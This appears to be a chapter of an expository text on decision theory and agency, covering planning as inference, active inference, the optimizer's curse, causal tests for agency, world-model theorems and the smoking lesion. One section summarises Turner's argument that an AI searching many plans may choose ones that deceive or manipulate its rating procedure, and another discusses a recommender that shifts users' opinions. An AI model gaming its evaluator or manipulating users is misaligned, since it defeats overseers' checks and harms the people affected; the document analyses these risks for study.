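Stored and computed policies differ most clearly when something changes. Suppose Mr Jones has worked out that he should check the traffic and drive if the road is clear, and he now does so every week. Then the price of parking rises by 40. Driving on a clear road is now worth 100 − 45 = 55, which is less than the 70 he gets from the train. If he works out his plan afresh, he will take the train without checking the traffic. If he follows his stored policy, he will keep driving until he has paid the higher price often enough to change it. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed from habitual control in people and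 animals in much the same way.

A stored policy can still be good because of predictions made during training, even if choosing by it no longer requires any. MuZero's network learns to imitate the choices recommended by its own search, which predicts what various actions would lead to. By the end of training, it played Atari games well even with only a single simulation per move, which means it was choosing by the stored policy. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on Ms. Pacman, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

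### Planning as inference

The procedures described so far compare plans and keep the one with the highest value. In *planning as inference*, the planner instead assumes that the plan has succeeded and infers which actions would best explain the success.

Suppose we hear that Mr Jones reached his meeting on time. We don't know how he travelled, and we thought beforehand that he was equally likely to take the train or the car. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he took the train is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. Mr Jones can do the same calculation before he leaves home, by treating his success as if he had already observed it:

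P(plan | success) ∝ P(success | plan) × P(plan)

This version ignores costs. To include them, the modeller replaces success with an artificial event whose probability rises in proportion to utility. If all the plans start out equally probable, the most probable plan given this event is the one with the highest expected utility, which for Mr Jones is to check the traffic first. The method is attractive because it lets an agent plan with the same algorithms that it uses to infer causes from evidence. A plan's prior probability can also represent a habit.

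Assuming success can distort an agent's beliefs. If Mr Jones assumes that he reached the meeting, his probability that the road was clear rises from 0.70 to about 0.83. He has learned nothing about the road, so believing the higher figure would be wishful thinking. He can use the assumption to choose an action, but he must keep 0.70 as his probability that the road was clear.

A related problem arises in versions that make the probability of the artificial event grow exponentially with utility. A guaranteed utility of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0 have the same expected utility, but taking exponentials gives e, or about 2.72, for the guaranteed option and (e² + 1)/2, or about 4.19, for the gamble. An agent that initially gave the two options equal probability would therefore infer that it should gamble with probability 0.61. The calculation favours the gamble because assuming that the artificial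 event occurred also means assuming that the gamble probably succeeded. Researchers avoid this by keeping the model's probabilities for chance events fixed while they infer the action.

### Desires as expected observations

*Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, also treats planning as inference, but it doesn't use a separate utility function. It represents what the agent wants as a probability distribution over observations, in which the observations the agent prefers have a high probability. The agent then favours plans with low *expected free energy*, G:

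G(plan) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, plan) ‖ q(s | plan))]

Here o is an observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and E is an average over the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The distribution p(o) represents the agent's preferences, and q represents its beliefs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

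The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Suppose Mr Jones's preferences give a probability of 0.99 to being on time and 0.01 to being late. Ignoring costs, the first term is 0.47 for the train and 1.39 for the car, so the train is better. If we set ln p(o) equal to the utility of o plus a constant, this term ranks plans as expected utility does.

The second term rewards learning. A reliable traffic report would remove Mr Jones's uncertainty about a road that is clear with probability 0.7, which lowers G by 0.61. Expected-utility scoring also gives the report value, but only because it could change his choice. In active inference, the report has this value even if Mr Jones is already on the train and can't act on it. That may be a reasonable account of curiosity, but it means the agent will sometimes give up something it wants to get information it can't use.

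Writing desires as probabilities has the odder consequence that an agent may reject a plan that is certain to give him what he wants. Suppose that Mr Jones's preferences give 0.9 to being on time, and that a neighbour offers him a lift that is certain to get him there on time. The lift has a G of 0.105. The train has a first term of 0.325, but if he can tell from his arrival time whether the trains are running properly, he also gains 0.325 in information, which brings G down to 0. The train's G is lower, so he should turn down the lift. The modeller can prevent this by moving the preferred probability closer to 1, but the 0.9 misdescribes his desire anyway, since he never wanted to be late one time in ten.

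Critics object that the theory merges desire with belief. A student may want to pass an exam but expect to fail it. Evidence that she will fail should change what she expects but not what she wants. If wanting to pass is just giving a high probability to passing, it is hard to see how she can want to pass while expecting to fail.

Defenders reply that the formula contains two different distributions. The student's q gives a high probability to failing, and her p gives a high probability to passing. New evidence changes q but not p, and the difference between them leads her to study. This answers the objection well and shows that active inference can describe agents like the student. However, it gives p exactly the role that desire has in other theories, so the theory still has both beliefs and desires, though it writes both as probabilities.

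### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

So far Mr Jones has had the right numbers, but real agents have to estimate how good their plans are. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if an agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the agent's estimate of each individual plan is as likely to be too high as too low.

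In the simplest example, three plans each have a true value of zero. The agent's estimates of those values have independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of three estimates averages 0.85. The agent therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With four plans the average disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

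Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment cannot be negative. The plan the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and a true value no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error averages zero because which plan is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the chosen plan's error must average zero or more.

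The problem shrinks when the plans are easier to tell apart. In a correction to the paper (2007), Smith and Winkler report that if the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. If the true values are −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment is 0.07. Errors that the plans share also matter less. If Mr Jones overestimates how much the meeting is worth, he overrates both the train and the car, so the error has little effect on which one he ranks higher.

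*The optimizer's curse* points out that when estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate may well be the best one to choose. The agent's mistake is to believe that estimate. The post describes the same bias in decision trees. If an agent chooses the better-looking option at each decision point and then averages the estimates of the options it chose, it will overestimate the value of the whole tree. This could mislead Mr Jones when he compares checking the traffic with simply taking the train. If his estimates for the train and the car are uncertain, picking the higher one after each possible report tends to inflate the estimated value of checking, but not that of a single plan chosen in advance.

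### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with what the agent believed about such plans beforehand. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, this moves every estimate towards the prior average m:

revised estimate = m + w × (estimate − m)

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

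If the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, w is close to 0 and the agent mostly ignores the estimates. In the example with three equally good plans, there are no real differences, so w is 0. An agent that knew this would revise all three estimates to zero and not be disappointed.

If every estimate is equally reliable and has the same prior, shrinking the estimates changes their values but not their ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, a reader gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Someone who goes by the labels will take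 the box marked 60.

The nine unreliable labels average 48.6 and vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone. The formula therefore gives a w of about 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 falls to about 49. The reliable box is now the best choice. The reader had actually put 45 coins in each of the other nine boxes.

It can be hard to know what to shrink an estimate towards. In the example, the agent can work this out from the labels and the dice, but an executive considering an unusual investment may have little to go on. Ben-Haim raises this problem and suggests a method that doesn't need a prior. The agent decides on the least it would accept, then chooses the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong, relative to its uncertainty, with the outcome still meeting that minimum. Someone who needs at least 48 coins would take the reliable box, because the box marked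 60 could contain as few as 41. The agent still needs to know roughly how uncertain each estimate is.

Shrinking can still be useful when its assumptions are imperfect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a shrinkage method in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

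### Searching for plans that score well

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that the same error becomes far more serious in a powerful AI that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest rating. Suppose its designers want diamonds and build in a procedure that predicts how many each plan would produce. The procedure will be wrong about some plans. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a long plan might do almost anything, so some plans will probably get an enormous rating by exploiting a flaw in the procedure. For instance, if a simulated person rates the plans, a plan might contain something that confuses or manipulates that person. The AI will choose these plans over plans that make diamonds.

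Turner's argument requires the rating errors to be enormous for a few plans, and those plans to be bad. The kind of error that Smith and Winkler studied isn't enough. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-rated of a million equally good plans is overrated by just under five standard deviations, which isn't catastrophic. Enormous errors on bad plans seem plausible, though, if the procedure has to rate plans unlike any it was designed for. Shrinking the estimates may not help much, because the search would also find plans for which the prior or the assumed uncertainty is wrong.

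Turner distinguishes agents that use ratings to choose between plans from agents that want high ratings. A person choosing what to do with his brother might think of a few outings and pick the one that sounds the most fun. He wants to have fun and doesn't want to be fooled about it. But for an agent that wants the high rating itself, a plan that fools the rating procedure is a success. Turner recommends against building agents of this second kind. He also thinks that an agent that wanted diamonds, and understood that it could make mistakes, would avoid looking for plans that might deceive it.

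Several commenters disagreed. One argued that an AI that searches for the best plan will outcompete one that doesn't, so designers can't simply give up such searches. Turner replied that considering every plan wastes computation, because the agent has to defend its rating procedure against its own search. He says he usually considers at most three plans.

The commenter answered that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and might come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that there is some risk and said the question is how large it is. He also said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

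Turner's argument is strongest against an agent that examines every plan and trusts its ratings completely. MuZero doesn't examine every plan, since its network proposes the moves worth trying. It also spends more simulations on moves that look good, which often exposes an overrated move, as happened with move B. But those simulations use the same learned model, so they can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Limiting the search to a few plans has a similar weakness, because whatever proposes the plans could favour ones that exploit the rating procedure.

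## Testing whether a system acts because of what its actions would cause

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They propose changing what a mouse's actions lead to and seeing whether its policy changes, to tell whether the mouse predicts where it will find cheese or just has a habit of turning right.

A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

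Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed calling a system an agent if citing a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent, since the rock's size is just what we would predict if its goal were to block the pipe. The test doesn't help with the mouse either, because "it always turns right" is already so short that mentioning cheese can't shorten it.

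### Rules that affect other rules

The diagram of the mouse, D → X → U, has no node for the ice. The ice determines how the mouse's position depends on its choice, so it is part of the rule for X and not a value that X can take. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule by which that variable depends on its causes:

mechanism of X: p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose (0.75)

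mechanism of U: q, the probability that the cheese is on the right (0.9)

mechanism of D: the mouse's policy (always go right)

An experimenter can intervene on these variables like any others. If changing q while holding everything else fixed changes the mouse's policy, the experimenter draws an arrow from q to the policy. The same test on p may add an arrow from p to the policy.

These arrows seem to point the wrong way because the rules for sliding on the ice and for finding cheese affect the mouse's choice, even though it chooses before it does either. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar arrow for Mr Jones, from the way his grass responds to water to his policy for the sprinkler. If someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water, he might water it less.

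Kenton and colleagues show that no influence travels back in time, using a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Suppose it chooses once a day. On Monday, the payout rule determines its reward, and the reward changes its policy. On Tuesday, it chooses according to the new policy and gets another reward. Every arrow points forward in time. If we leave out Monday's choice and reward but keep their effect, an arrow runs directly from the payout rule to Tuesday's policy. The payout rule is the same on both days, so one node can represent it, with another arrow to Tuesday's reward. The rule already in force on Monday influences Tuesday's choice, although the graph seems to show Tuesday's reward doing so.

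*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this way of condensing a long learning process into a single graph. In one example, someone brushes his teeth twice a day because unbrushed teeth decay. The way teeth decay affects how often he brushes, and his brushing then affects his teeth.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past, by means of the agent's model of the future. Kenton and colleagues say their definition closely matches his. The model is the most important part of this description, because an agent can respond only to the future it predicts. If someone plans to salt the ice tonight and the mouse has no way of knowing, tomorrow's ice has no influence on what the mouse does today. If a gardener hears that a drought is coming and plants cactuses, the forecast influences him even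 if the drought never comes.

### The mouse on different ice

With p and q in place of 0.75 and 0.9, the mouse's chance of eating if it chooses right is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting its chance if it chooses left gives the advantage of going right:

advantage of right = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

| Stays on course (p) | Cheese on right (q) | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
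| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, and so does making the mouse slip more than half the time. Changing the ice is the more revealing test. A mouse that slips three times out of four should aim away from the cheese, but one that simply heads for where the cheese usually is would keep going right and eat only 30% of the time. If p or q is 0.5, the mouse's choice doesn't affect its chance of eating.

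The experimenter has to choose changes that alter what the mouse should do. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the advantage of going right shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16, but right is still best, so a mouse that understood the ice perfectly would behave exactly like one that always turned right.

### Whether the agent can find out

The mouse must also be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from later ones, which it can't. In an experiment with many trials, the experimenter could move the cheese to the left in every trial and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. This changes the mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to it. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has settled on going right, then moves the cheese for a single trial with nothing to signal the move, even the cleverest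 mouse will go right.

The same distinction explains why an arrow runs to Mr Jones's policy from the way his grass grows, but not from the colour of the grass on a particular day. He can adapt to a new type of grass if he knows about it, but he can't adapt his decision on Saturday to someone painting the lawn on Sunday unless he expects it.

An experimenter can tell a person what has changed, but a mouse has to learn it, usually over repeated trials, which weakens the test. Suppose a mouse makes no predictions and just becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before getting cheese. After the cheese moves, the mouse will keep turning right for a while, then find that turning left gets it the cheese, and switch. It passes the test because it has adapted its policy to a change in what its actions cause. Passing therefore shows that the location of the cheese affects the mouse's policy,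 but not that the effect depends on a prediction. To test for prediction, psychologists have devised experiments in which animals have to choose before they can learn from new rewards.

### What the mouse wants and what it uses

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it presumably wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way to get it. Kenton and colleagues separate this goal from the means to it by cutting links in the causal chain, again in a way the mouse can learn about.

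The experimenter can test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by cutting the link between position and cheese, for example by using a lottery to decide whether the mouse gets any, wherever it ends up. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the right-hand square is also pleasantly warm, the mouse may still aim left when it usually slips, so as to end up on the right. In that case, it would value being on the right for its own sake.

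Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice causes. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position, perhaps by placing the mouse on a random side. Its choice no longer affects anything, so it has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. If the smell of cheese simply makes the mouse turn, it will keep turning towards the cheese even when turning achieves nothing, and its response will fail the test.

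An arrow between mechanisms is called *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the supposed goal, but disappears when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the choice. In the mouse example, the arrow from q to the policy is terminal and the arrow from p to the policy is not.

### Discovering agents by experiment

So far we have known that the mouse makes the decision. Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for identifying which variables, if any, belong to an agent, starting from a list of variables and their mechanisms.

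For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse's world has three variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. Next, the experimenter tests whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. The remaining variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's world has one terminal arrow, from q to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

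Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram, given five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions lead to its own utilities and form one connected group with them, and no such group contains more than one agent.
- Whatever rules the experimenter sets, every agent chooses its best policy in every situation, given what the other agents do.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
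- Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Without the first assumption, the procedure can miscount agents. It treats a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share a single utility. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

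The second assumption would be hard for a mouse to meet. The fourth also limits what the theorem establishes, because it assumes that only decisions respond in the way decisions do. The theorem therefore shows that these experiments will find any ideal agents in a system, but not that everything the experiments pick out in an arbitrary system is an agent. Someone also has to decide beforehand which variables to include and which of them are mechanisms, and it isn't obvious how to do this for systems such as an ant or a spinal reflex.

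Thinking through experiments can expose a mistake even when nobody can run them all. Everitt and colleagues had earlier considered a recommendation system that might push people towards extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Their diagram had no path from a user's changed opinions to the system's reward, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

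Kenton and colleagues consider where the predictions come from. If the model learned from past users' clicks, its predictions depend on how recommendations changed those users' opinions, because those changes affected what they clicked. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then lead to different predictions and a different policy. The system would be adapting to its influence on people's opinions, which is evidence that it influences them in a goal-directed way. The original diagram is the same whether or not the system adapts like this, because the connection is between mechanisms, which it doesn't show.

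### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect, it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that designed it, taken together, as an agent.

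They say much the same about policies learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The policy is usually frozen once training ends. If someone then reversed the controls of a video game, the frozen policy would in general keep pressing the old buttons, but retraining would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore part of the agent, and the learned policy alone is generally not an agent.

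Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. As an explanation this seems right, though it may look like an evasion, because we asked about the thermostat and the answer is about its engineers. A thermostat keeps the room comfortable because its designer predicted what such a switch would do. That prediction, which was in the designer's mind rather than in the thermostat, is a present cause of the sort that Hempel and Oppenheim were looking for.

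The criterion is less satisfactory for sorting objects into agents and non-agents, because nearly anything useful becomes part of an agent once we include enough of its history. If a plumber picked our rock because it fitted the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would pass. The choice of variables can also change what counts as the agent's decision. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision. They find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but it doesn't mean that the thermometer decided anything.

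Which system we should consider also depends on what we want to know. We might well mention the factory that made a robot vacuum cleaner to explain why it suits the floors in its owner's house. But to predict whether it will cope with a new carpet tomorrow, we need to know what the robot itself can adapt to. The criterion works for both purposes as long as we specify the system and how long it has to adapt.

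MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point using Dennett's four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian creatures by experience, Popperian creatures by planning and Gregorian creatures by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. In the mouse's case, if the cheese moved permanently to the left, mice born with a tendency to turn left would eat more and leave more offspring. A single mouse could learn to turn left after several failed trials. A mouse that saw the cheese move and could predict the result could turn left the first time.

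MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts. One measure of how well it adapts is *regret*, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. A mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese moves has a regret of 0.40 per trial. If it takes 50 trials to switch, it misses about 20 pieces of cheese, while a mouse that plans misses none.

They place language models at the highest level, because these models learn a great deal from people in training and can learn some things from their prompts. So a network whose weights are frozen may still be able to adapt. If a prompt explains that the controls are reversed and the model then presses the right buttons, its policy already covered that case and needed no further training.

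### What an agent needs to know to adapt at once

Evolution can adapt a species, and trial and error can adapt an individual, without any prediction. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent can do well immediately after any of a large enough range of changes, knowing only what has changed, it must have learned a causal model of its environment.

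The neighbour who sees green grass shows why. If she has to guess whether the sprinkler was on, she should guess "on", which has a probability of 0.59. If someone then tells her that a prankster painted the lawn, that probability returns to 0.30 and she should guess "off". If she thought that the colour of grass controls sprinklers, she would keep guessing "on" and be wrong 70% of the time. To adapt to the paint, she has to know that the sprinkler affects the grass and not the reverse.

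Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward and has to judge which patients are most at risk. All the patients there have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To do well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

Their proof works in the other direction, by showing that an observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices. The mouse illustrates the idea. Suppose the experimenter offers it a guaranteed payment for choosing left, measured on the same scale as the cheese. Choosing right is worth 0.70 and choosing left is worth 0.30 plus the payment, so the mouse switches to left when the payment passes 0.40. An observer can find this point by raising the payment and watching the mouse. If the observer already knows that q is 0.9, the ice can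 be worked out:

(2p − 1) × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.40

2p − 1 = 0.5, so p = 0.75

The observer has measured how slippery the ice is without seeing the mouse slip. The observer can also work out q, the probability that the cheese is on the right when the experimenter doesn't intervene. Suppose q is 0.9, and the experimenter moves the cheese to the left with probability r, which the mouse knows. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 × (1 − r), which falls to one half when r is 4/9. The mouse switches from right to left at that point, so the observer can calculate that q is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 4/9), or 0.9.

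Richens and Everitt's proof uses random mixtures of changes, like the one with the moved cheese, and finds the mixtures at which the best policy flips. From these flipping points, an observer can work out which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that affect the agent's utility, including those the agent never observes. If the agent's choices are only nearly the best, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. As long as the agent's regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

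The result holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable affects the utility without changing which policy is best. For instance, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

A bigger limitation is that the agent has to cope with every change in a very large set, which includes setting, shifting or scrambling any variable in the environment, and every random mixture of such changes. No mouse or gardener could do this, and an agent that copes with fewer changes needs to know less. If only the location of the cheese ever changes, the mouse needs to know that p is above one half, but not its exact value, since 0.6 and 0.9 would lead to the same choices. If the mouse only ever has to decide whether to accept payments in one unchanging world, it could remember the number 0.40 and know nothing separately about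 ice or cheese.

The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment, such as the neighbour's guess, which doesn't turn the sprinkler on. The mouse gets cheese by changing its position, so the proof doesn't cover its task, and the calculations above illustrate the method but are not an instance of the theorem. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, does this.

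### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in a world that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of long-term goals must have an internal model of its world. For such agents, their conclusion contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting without any internal representation.

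*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains that researchers use the term "world model" for several different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent has at least two actions, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. The mouse's three squares would meet these assumptions if the mouse could walk back to the middle.

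In their set-up, a goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent doesn't need to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then guarantees that an observer can recover each probability P from the agent's policy with an error of no more than

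√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mouse's P of 0.75 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 if n is 11, and 0.065 if n is 101. The error can be small even for an agent that performs poorly, if its goals are long enough. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving goals of depth 1,001 would still have to encode P to within about 0.06.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, we could ask the mouse to try 20 times to go right from the middle, and to bet on the result. It can bet that it will stay on course at most k times or more than k times, and its first move shows which bet it chose. If P is 0.75, the mouse has a better than even chance of staying on course more than 14 times, but a worse than even chance of doing so more than 15 times. A competent mouse therefore changes its bet when k goes from 14 to 15, and the observer can infer that P is around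 15 out of 20. More attempts give a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks as the goals get longer.

The argument fails for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needs no world model in their sense. Its choices may show which action is more likely to work, but they put almost no limits on what the probabilities are.

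They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method produced more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals, and the errors fell roughly as the theorem predicts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked when the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, though the environment was small.

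The result assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which isn't true in most real situations, such as when the mouse can't see the cheese. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments where the agent sees only part of the state, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed world. Suppose two things always change together, such as a barometer's needle and the air pressure. An agent that can predict both may be able to reach any goal in the world as it is without knowing which causes the other, but it will need to know this once someone breaks the barometer.

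### Having a model and using it

These theorems improve on the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem is often quoted, and people usually take it to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But a regulator could meet the theorem's requirement by responding to every state in the same way, which would make it a poor model of the system.

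The theorems also prove more than the classical ones in decision theory, which show that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility. We may be able to fit some beliefs and a utility function even to random behaviour, and we would learn nothing from that fit about what the system has learned. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities in the environment, which a system could hardly match by accident across hundreds of goals.

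They can do this only because they assume that the agent succeeds. The mouse in the earlier example wrongly expects the cheese to be on the left with probability 0.9, so it goes left and would need a payment of 0.40 to go right. An observer who knew how slippery the ice was could infer from this that q is 0.1, but that value reflects the mouse's belief rather than the cheese's actual location. Richens and colleagues note that their proof also works if we assume that an agent does well by the standards of its own model rather than in reality. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs.

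The more serious objection is that an observer may be able to extract a model from a policy even if the agent never uses that model. A system could look up each action in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and situation. It would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could calculate the ice from the table's entries, but the system would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

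Such a table would be far too large to store for all but the smallest worlds, so an agent that can pursue very many goals probably computes its actions in a way that needs less storage. One obvious way is to predict the actions' consequences, but the theorem doesn't establish how the computation works. Testing whether a prediction causes the action requires finding the prediction inside the system, changing it and checking whether the action changes too.

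## Plans whose consequences involve the agent's own choices and desires

Most of the predictions so far were about things outside the agent, such as ice, cheese and traffic. But an agent sometimes has to predict its own choices and desires too. Its desire to do something may be a sign of something bad, its choice may be evidence of what someone else has already done, and its action may change what it wants. In these cases it is harder to work out which plan has the best consequences.

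### The smoking lesion

Philosophers often discuss an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless. Smokers there get cancer more often than other people, but only because a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to smoking and −100 to getting cancer. The probability of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. Half the population has the lesion, as do 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether it has the lesion.

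*Evidential decision theory*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, so smoking is worth 10 − 66 = −56

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, so abstaining is worth −24

*Causal decision theory* instead uses the probability that each outcome would have if the agent intervened to perform the act. Neither smoking nor abstaining affects the lesion, so the chance of cancer is the same for both:

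P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Smoking is then worth 10 − 45 = −35 and abstaining is worth −45, so the agent should smoke.

An insurer who learns only that someone smokes should use the figure of 0.66. The agent is in a different position because it decides whether it smokes. An observer can describe the population by multiplying three probabilities:

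P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that an observer who becomes the agent should delete the middle factor, just as any intervention deletes the arrows into the variable it sets. The other two factors give the 0.45.

Abstaining would give the agent better news about its health without improving its health. David Lewis called this an "irrational policy of managing the news".

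### The tickle defence

Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells tried to show that evidential decision theory recommends the same choices as causal decision theory once we describe the agent properly. They argued that the lesion affects a rational agent's choice only by giving it a desire to smoke. An agent that has noticed this desire already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. Philosophers call this the *tickle* defence because the agent notices its desire much as it might notice a tickle.

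Suppose that nine in ten people with the lesion crave smoking, as do one in ten people without it, and that seven in eight people with the craving smoke, as do one in eight people without it. These figures are consistent with the earlier ones. For simplicity, smoking is worth 10 with or without the craving.

| What the agent notices | Chance of lesion | Chance of cancer | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
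|---|---|---|---|---|
| A craving | 0.9 | 0.73 | −63 | −73 |
| No craving | 0.1 | 0.17 | −7 | −17 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both rows. The earlier figure for smoking, −56, was low because most smokers are in the first row and most nonsmokers are in the second. An agent that knows its row has no reason to compare itself with people in the other.

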